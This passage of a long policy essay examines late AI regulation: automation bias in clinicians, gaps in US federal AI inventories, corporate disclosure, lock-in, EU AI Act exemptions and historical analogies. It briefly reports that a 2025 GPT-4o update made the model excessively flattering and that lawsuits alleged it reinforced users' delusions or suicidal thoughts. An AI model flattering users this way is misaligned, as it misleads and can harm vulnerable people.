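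A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an agency need only have someone approve each result. Discretion requires more of the person, but Green cites many studies in which people could not tell good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they were correct. American judges often overrode risk scores, but mostly to detain people whom the tool had recommended for release. They were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defined "meaningful" involvement.

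Green also objects that these policies do damage even where the human check fails. They make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. British GPs raised a similar complaint when NHS England made them liable for AI scribes they could not vet.

The evidence is mixed. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistakes of a tool that scored the risk to children. His evidence also predates ChatGPT and mostly concerns predictions about people. Someone checking a summary can compare it with the original, without having to judge an uncertain future as they would with a risk score.

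### Experiments with wrong advice

More recent experiments have tested chatbots directly, measuring *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically.

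Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers.

| Measure | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
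| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

Both differences are statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The effect on the doctors who received bad advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages presumably also include the three cases with correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three.

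The Pakistani trial was small and used written cases instead of patients. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is, since incorrect AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect the doctors from flawed advice.

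Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
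| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product would probably err less often than 12 times in 40, so the total harm in a clinic would be smaller. But radiologists who rarely saw the product fail might be less alert when it did.

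People can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 residents and attending physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, as Green would expect, but others may not have known how to prompt the model well.

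A trial in real clinical work gives a more reassuring result. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers tried to tell notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. They did little better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but the comparison did not test whether they would have caught planted errors.

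### When checking is cheap

The best reply to Green is that checking works when errors can be found quickly. Suppose AI saves a lawyer three hours on a brief with 20 citations. If each case takes three minutes to look up, checking takes one hour and the lawyer still saves two. But to check a diagnosis properly, a doctor has to work through the case again, which may take as long as doing it without AI. The duty to check then removes the reason for using the tool, and a busy doctor has a strong incentive to skim.

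Research on automation bias supports this reply. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

But someone still has to do even an easy check, as lawyers' fake citations show. The effort also depends on what people are checking. A database can show within seconds that a case exists, but a lawyer has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

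A clinician who reads an AI scribe's note straight after the consultation can check it reasonably well from memory. The check is much weaker at the end of a day with 30 patients. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because a fluent note looks complete even when a word is missing.

Institutions can make checking easier by giving the reviewer the sources, as Judge Wingate's office now does with cited cases. Asking the AI to explain itself is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong answers more. Reviewers can check the AI's work against an original document, but an explanation from the same system also needs checking.

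Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify in writing why it suits the decision and to give evidence that the planned human checks work. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. An institution whose staff already use a chatbot can no longer do this before adoption, but it can still test its human checks. A hospital could put known errors into a sample of practice notes and count how many its clinicians find. If they found only a quarter, the hospital would know that requiring clinicians to check was not enough.

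### What federal inventories miss

American federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. At 11 agencies that GAO examined, the number of generative AI uses listed rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The inventories count projects, not people, so actual use may not have grown ninefold. Of the 282 entries, 159 were still being planned, purchased or developed. A single entry can be a chatbot for a whole department, while an employee who pastes text into a public chatbot presumably doesn't appear at all.

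Definitions affect the count too. NASA listed generative AI uses in 2023 but none in 2024. Its officials said a clearer definition of research and development had lowered its total number of AI entries, which may explain the change.

GAO also found duplicate entries and empty fields, although it considered the data good enough for a general overview. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO had found complete information at only five. It recommended corrections, but as of July 2025 none of the nine agencies in both reviews had done enough for GAO to close its recommendation.

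The Pentagon is exempt from the public inventories. It reported 378 AI uses internally as of February 2026, according to GAO. By April, users of GenAI.mil had built 100,000 agents. A list that counts the platform as one use would be accurate but would show almost nothing about what those agents do.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory of its AI uses for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses. Six months later, the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

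The inspector general also disagreed with SBA managers, who said the fraud model was not *high-impact* even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. Federal policy classes AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, for example on someone's access to government services. An agency has to assess the impact of such a system before deploying it. Agencies classify their own systems, so they can avoid the stricter rules by deciding that a system is not high-impact.

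The inventory was useful in this case because the inspector general audited it and identified the missing project by comparing the list with the agency's actual work. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting every AI use.

Even a complete inventory of AI tools may include little about their quality. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 list contained the required information but little detail on how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

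### Lessons that agencies did not record

An inventory is more useful if the institution also records what worked. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because their policies didn't require it.

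Veterans Affairs tested a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the system in January 2023 because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Officials did not write down what they had learned, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then extended the contract by a year, so colleagues elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model without knowing about its weakness. FEMA has since retired the model.

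Late oversight is even harder when the vendor introduced the AI. The General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the software came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. GAO warns that agencies that acquire AI this way may have no contract terms covering it, which could leave them with unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. FEMA had a related problem. To meet its deadlines, it used an existing contract to buy a tool that helped communities plan for disasters, so it could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.

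An institution can fix gaps in one contract when it signs the next. Early contracts for Maven, which analyses military images, lacked clear requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to account. They added performance requirements to later contracts. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons.

### What large companies disclose

Private companies also seem to produce strategies and committees more readily than working controls. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined 2,972 companies, most of them large, in 11 sectors.

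| What the company reports | Share of companies |
| --- | --- |
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

By this count, only about 80 companies reported a register, the corporate equivalent of a federal inventory. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight. The others may have identified risks without deciding who should intervene.

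These figures only measure what companies disclose. The researchers used a language model to search annual reports, policies and websites, and counted only what a company stated explicitly. Staff spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. A company with an internal register that it never mentions in public would count as having none, unless it told the researchers.

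Summaries of the review tend to omit this distinction. Fowler (2026), in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, writes that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments. Fowler works for the foundation, but in its own report 72% is the share of companies that do not *disclose* conducting any. The share that conduct none is probably lower, because companies have little reason to publish internal assessments. They have more reason to publicise a strategy, which may explain part of the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

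Disclosure bias explains gaps that affect staff directly less convincingly. According to Fowler, only 2% of companies reported having a complaints mechanism for AI, and such a mechanism is of little use if the company doesn't publicize it. Thomson Reuters reports that 76% of companies with an AI strategy had management-level oversight, but at most 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees.

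## How can delay make an unsafe default permanent?

All of the late rules in the previous section let people keep using AI. Liu argues that governance lag matters because it determines whether institutions can detect harms before these become entrenched. The *lock-in argument* goes further and claims that a late rule will leave an unsafe default in place even when everyone knows about it:

1. Early users settle on one tool, setting or habit, which becomes the default.
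2. The default is less safe than an available alternative.
3. The more people use the default, the more it costs to change.
4. So when a rule finally arrives, change costs more than the institution will pay, and the default stays.

People sometimes settle on one tool without anyone choosing it for them, as most AI users in Bagla and colleagues' hospital survey did with OpenEvidence. But early favourites can disappear quickly, as the Air Force's chatbot NIPRGPT did.

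Whether a safer alternative exists depends on the case. In the Turkish school experiment, the tutor was safer than the ordinary chatbot. The alternative to AI scribes is less clearly safer, because clinicians' own notes also contain errors.

Delay locks in an unsafe default only if the cost of switching rises per user, or if the people who pay for the change have more influence than the people it would protect. A higher total cost isn't enough. A hospital with 600 users has more people to retrain than one with 60, but switching also prevents ten times as many mistakes. If costs and benefits grow in proportion, waiting doesn't make the change less worthwhile. Increasing returns, loss of skill, political support and legal exemptions could each either raise the cost per user or give more influence to the people who pay.

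### Increasing returns

A technology has *increasing returns* if each new user makes it more attractive to the next, for example because more colleagues can help with it and more products work with it. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that small early accidents can determine which such technology everyone ends up using, and that it may be the worse one. Paul David gave the keyboard as an example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout.

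Suppose clinicians at a hospital use one AI tool, and a safer one would prevent $100 of harm per user per year. Switching costs each user $20 for training, plus 50 cents for every person who uses the old tool, because colleagues have shared templates and built links to other systems that would need redoing.

| Users of the old tool | Switching cost per user | Total switching cost | Harm prevented in the first year | Net result after one year |
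| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | $40 | $1,600 | $4,000 | +$2,400 |
| 100 | $70 | $7,000 | $10,000 | +$3,000 |
| 160 | $100 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $0 |
| 240 | $140 | $33,600 | $24,000 | −$9,600 |

If the hospital looks only at the first year, it will switch with 100 users but not with 240, although the tools are the same. If switching cost a flat $20 per user, it would pay off with any number of users.

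Whether the hospital refuses to switch also depends on how far ahead it looks. It pays the switching cost once, but the safer tool prevents harm every year. With 240 users, switching would leave the hospital $14,400 better off after two years. Increasing returns therefore produce lasting lock-in only if switching costs are very high or the people in charge are short-sighted.

Public institutions may often be short-sighted in this way. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that politicians tend to give less weight to effects that come after the next election. He adds that people often design political rules to be hard to change, and that politics lacks the competition that can drive a badly run firm out of business.

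QWERTY is a disputed example of lock-in. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. If Dvorak was hardly better, people kept QWERTY because they had little to gain from switching. Likewise, a popular AI tool's survival is not evidence of lock-in unless someone has found a better one.

Chatbots probably have weaker increasing returns than keyboards, because they accept ordinary language and users can take most of what they have learned to a competitor. Increasing returns are stronger for an AI scribe that writes into patient records or an agent that a whole team has connected to its files.

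### Loss of skill

An institution may also find it hard to withdraw a tool because its staff have become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and switched it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in about the three months after it.

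| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In 1,000 such examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients.

Both current rates are below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant for examinations with AI. A hospital deciding whether to keep the system could miss this if it compared only current results. AI would seem to add 2.9 points, and switching it off would look harmful. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days.

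The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795. Busier doctors may have been less thorough, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and age group, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The decline was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could mean that unusually good results were returning to normal.

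Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. In its search, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that measured this effect directly.

A newer Norwegian trial is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

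| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after it stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may be temporary. But the Norwegian result for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

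A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may also improve through ordinary practice in that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

The evidence for temporary loss of skill is suggestive, but the evidence for permanent loss is weak. If skills return after a tool is removed, a hospital can still withdraw it, though patients may receive worse care during the transition. However, the studies followed doctors who had learned to work without AI, and doctors who have used it since training may have no earlier skill to recover.

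### Firms that become too big to ban

A popular product also creates a group of people who will defend it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the American law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes how companies can exploit this. A regulatory entrepreneur's business plan depends on changing the law. Uber and Airbnb are standard examples. Such a company starts in a legal grey area and grows quickly, aiming to become "too big to ban" before officials act. It can then ask its customers to lobby for it.

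In 2015 New York City considered limiting the number of cars working for companies such as Uber. Uber added a feature to its app that warned customers that the proposal would mean long waits, and the city shelved it. In 2018 the city adopted a limit and set minimum pay for drivers. Uber's popularity had protected it from the limit for three years, but the city could still regulate it, even though it was too big to ban.

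AI companies have many users to mobilise, but people who use AI secretly at work, such as a nurse whose hospital doesn't know she uses a chatbot, can't easily campaign for it. This mechanism is therefore likely to be strongest where vendors sell openly or leaders have ordered staff to use AI.

Companies also lobby directly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that found 69% of European Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organisations. The figures are evidence of access, but they don't show that the meetings changed the law.

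### Exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts many products already on the market. American lawmakers did something similar in 1976 for existing chemicals and medical devices. The Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system, they must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets these requirements.

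These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own confirmation that standards and compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead.

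The delay has a lasting effect because, under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore escape duties it would have had to meet from its first day under the original timetable.

The exemption goes well beyond protecting people who already rely on a product, because it also covers future customers. According to the amending regulation, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. If ten employers use a hiring tool on the deadline, another thousand can buy it later.

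The EU could have chosen differently, and for some other products it did.

| AI already on the market | What the amended Act requires |
| --- | --- |
| Systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | The ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video that were on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
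| High-risk systems for public authorities | Providers and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Most other high-risk systems | Nothing, until the design changes significantly |

The ban on sexual images is evidence against the lock-in argument. The European Union added it because such systems had spread widely since 2024, and it gave existing ones no permanent exemption. But these tools had few respectable defenders. Hiring tools have paying customers who would object to losing them, and that may be partly why the EU has treated them more leniently.

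The Act's explanatory text gives other reasons, including legal certainty, time to adapt and the continued use of AI systems (*Recital 177*, European Commission website). These are reasonable grounds for a transition period, but they don't explain why most private systems have no final deadline when public ones do.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, told Soares that an existing hiring tool "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned that companies had an incentive to release their riskiest systems early. Both spoke before lawmakers agreed on the amendments, but the final text kept the exemption. Soares gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for systems used by public authorities, but the correct date is 2 August 2030. The later deadline applies to certain large EU databases.

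Other laws, including those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to an exempt tool. A rejected applicant can sue, but first has to suspect that the tool was at fault.

### What counts as a significant change?

The length of the exemption depends on how regulators interpret a "significant change". Recital 177 equates this in substance with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Automatic learning after release doesn't count if the provider planned and assessed it in advance.

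CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, applies the definition to a shop chain that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the chain later uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, this is probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The chain uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
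- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications.
- It changes how much weight the tool gives to different qualities.
- The vendor replaces the underlying AI model with a newer version.

The definition of "substantial modification" fits exempt systems badly because it compares the new version with one that has passed an assessment. A tool that was on sale before the deadline may never have had an assessment under the Act. The binding article also mentions only changes in design, while the recital adds changes in intended purpose. If an employer starts using an unchanged tool for promotions, that change might count under the recital but not under the article. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the term.

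The exemption also gives providers a reason not to improve their products. If a better version requires a full conformity assessment and the old one requires none, a provider may keep selling the old one. General EU guidance treats routine software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, so small security fixes should not end the exemption, but a redesign that made a hiring tool fairer might.

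Competition may push companies to update their products anyway. A chatbot with a two-year-old model is hard to sell, so many products will probably change enough to lose their exemption within a few years. But a simple scoring program could stay the same for a decade, and the exemption may matter most for these programs.

A system can also become less safe without any change to its own design. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm program was built for the old scores and starts to perform worse. The alarm program's provider has changed nothing, so the program would remain exempt.

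### Can software be corrected overnight?

The classic examples of lock-in involve machines, which owners have to replace one by one. But an AI company can change a cloud service for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. With OpenClaw, by contrast, each user had to install the safer version.

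Central control makes it easier for the vendor to correct an unsafe default, but the hospital or school has to persuade the vendor to act. The vendor can also replace a safe setting with an unsafe one overnight. And an update doesn't change what people have learned to do, so a student who uses a chatbot to avoid thinking can keep doing that with a better one.

Supporters of waiting also argue that early rules can lock in mistakes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and its draft classified AI by intended purpose. That works for a program that ranks applicants, but a chatbot has no single purpose. Before adopting the Act, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, but the high-risk rules still depend on intended purpose.

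The result is uncertainty about the kind of use that workers start themselves. A company that builds a recruiting tool on top of a general AI system becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on that role's duties. But CERRE considers the legal position unclear when a company's personnel staff use an ordinary AI assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, or when university teachers use one to write sample answers for grading exams. An agent might even start doing high-risk work that nobody deployed it to do.

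So the Act is evidence for both sides. Lawmakers could correct the draft because they had not yet adopted it, but they kept the early decision to classify by purpose. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) recommends treating rules as interventions that regulators monitor and revise, since companies adapt to them. This would make early mistakes less damaging, but every revision is an opportunity to weaken a rule. In 2026 the EU used one revision to ban a new harm and to postpone the high-risk duties.

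### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users may also resist correction because they are attached to a product. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists attachment and lock-in among the social processes that could shape the future of AI. He also criticises forecasts in which harms only reinforce each other for leaving out people and institutions that push back. Both attachment and pushback occurred with GPT-4o.

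On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the old model as a friend or said they relied on it for emotional support. The next day OpenAI announced that it would bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. Critics considered GPT-4o too eager to please, and lawsuits later alleged that it had reinforced some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

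Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from people who liked it had influenced the personality of newer models. Protests continued, but they did not bring it back.

The 0.1% figure exaggerates how far interest had declined, because free ChatGPT users could no longer choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people. They were too few to stop the company, but losing the model may have been serious for some of them.

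This case was relatively easy to correct. OpenAI controlled the model, had newer ones to offer and probably saved money and effort by retiring it. No regulator had to overcome the company's opposition. If a product were both risky and profitable, the company and attached users would both resist correction, as New York's officials found with Uber in 2015.

### Collingridge's remedy

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge recommended that people who can't foresee a technology's effects choose options that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it costs little. He did not conclude from his dilemma that governments should regulate every technology early, but he advised keeping alternatives available and distrusted large projects that take years to build and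 work at only one scale.

An institution adopting AI could sign short contracts, keep records in a form that staff can export, and keep usage logs that reveal errors. A hospital could have its doctors do some of their work without AI, which would preserve their skills and reveal any decline. Lawmakers could give every exemption an end date, as the EU did for public authorities.

Such measures can help even if nobody knows at the start which tool is safer. Suppose the hypothetical hospital had required standard templates and simple links between systems, and this had cut the extra switching cost from 50 cents to 10 cents per colleague. With 240 users, switching would then cost $44 each, or $10,560 in total, and would prevent $24,000 of harm in the first year. The hospital would gain $13,440 from the switch instead of losing $9,600.

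The remedy works less well for grassroots adoption, because the institution doesn't choose the tool. It can still approve an alternative that is easy to replace, though that alternative may be less convenient. An AI scribe that writes directly into patient records saves more time than one that produces a separate text file, but it is harder to remove.

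## What do older technologies show about late rules?

Few AI products are old enough to show whether delay makes an unsafe default permanent, but five older technologies have longer records. Each was widely used before a rule or a safer default arrived, and researchers or auditors measured some of what followed.

| Technology | Wide use | Late rule | What the rule left alone | Measured outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
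| Industrial chemicals (US) | By the mid-20th century | 1976, reformed in 2016 | About 62,000 chemicals already on the market | Limits on five existing chemicals or groups by 2013 |
| Medical devices (US) | Before 1976 | 1976 | Devices already on sale, and an easier route for new ones like them | Recalls of 11% of devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 |
| Keyhole gallbladder surgery (US) | 1990 to 1992 | New York guidelines, 1992 | Surgeons in other states | Major injuries in Connecticut: 0.04% in 1989, 0.24% in 1991, 0.11% in 1993 |
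| Cars (US) | 1920s | Federal standards from 1968 | Cars already built | Deaths per 100 million miles: 5.5 in 1966, 1.1 in 2012 |
| MongoDB databases | Early 2010s | Safer defaults in 2014 and 2017 | Databases already running | Open databases: about 30,000 in 2015, roughly 49,000 in 2020 |

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. They could keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce and did not have to supply safety data on them. To restrict one of these, the EPA had to gather the evidence itself and show an "unreasonable risk".

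GAO reported in 1994 that EPA had reviewed the risks of about 1,200 existing chemicals, or about 2% of the total. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* reports that by 2013 EPA had banned or limited five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Congress had ordered EPA to regulate one of these groups, PCBs, in the act itself. The 1994 report gives a total of nine regulated chemicals, probably because it includes new ones.

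In 1989 EPA ordered a phase-out of most uses of asbestos, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court threw the rule out two years later because EPA had not based it on "substantial evidence", as GAO recounted in 2009. Asbestos remained legal, but American use fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than 1,000 in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. Sick workers had sued manufacturers, and many companies switched to other materials.

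The 2016 reform requires EPA to choose high-priority chemicals and evaluate them by a deadline. EPA must judge the risk without considering the cost of a restriction, and it no longer has to show that it picked the least burdensome restriction. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

But the reform did not end the backlog. EPA must have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time, and each takes about three years. At that minimum rate, evaluating 62,000 chemicals would take more than 9,000 years. EPA doesn't need to evaluate them all, because many are no longer in production or probably pose little risk, but it has to decide which ones to leave until later.

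Most AI models are out of date within two years, while a factory can make the same solvent for 50. AI and chemicals are more alike in the burden of proof. If an employer can restrict a tool only after showing harm, it needs records of how staff use the tool, and it usually has none for shadow AI, the tools staff use without approval.

### Medical devices

In the same year, Congress gave the FDA power to review medical devices before sale. Most new devices that need FDA review take a route called *510(k)*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, the *predicate*. The first predicates were devices already on sale in 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed. Once the FDA clears a device, other manufacturers can use it as a predicate, so a chain of clearances can lead back to a product that nobody tested to modern standards.

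The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, came from such a chain. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its predicates back more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The manufacturer recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

Two larger studies examined how often problems pass along these chains. Alexander Everhart and colleagues followed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% were later recalled in one of the two more serious categories, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. MedTech Dive reports that devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled themselves, which would be a recall rate of about 20%.

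*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, looked only at Class I recalls, which the FDA reserves for defects likely to cause serious harm or death. It identified 156 devices with such recalls between 2017 and 2021. The law allows a recalled device to serve as a predicate, and at least 56 of the 156 had a predicate that had itself been through a Class I recall. Devices with such predicates were about six times as likely to have a Class I recall as similar devices without them.

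This is good evidence that known defects spread through the exemption, but not that older products are more dangerous. Everhart and colleagues found that devices with older predicates had fewer recalls, perhaps because a product that has sold for decades without trouble is a sound model to copy. Fuller review before sale might not have prevented the recalls. In a study of 193 high-risk devices that had gone through the FDA's strictest process, most features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls (RAPS, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*).

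This applies directly to some AI, since most of the AI-enabled devices the FDA has authorised came through 510(k). But a general chatbot doesn't need a predicate. The exemption in the EU AI Act also works differently, because it favours old designs, while 510(k) helps new ones onto the market.

### Keyhole gallbladder surgery

Keyhole surgery is the closest match to the way professionals have taken up AI on their own initiative. The surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a video screen, instead of opening the abdomen. The most feared mistake is injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine and can take major surgery to repair.

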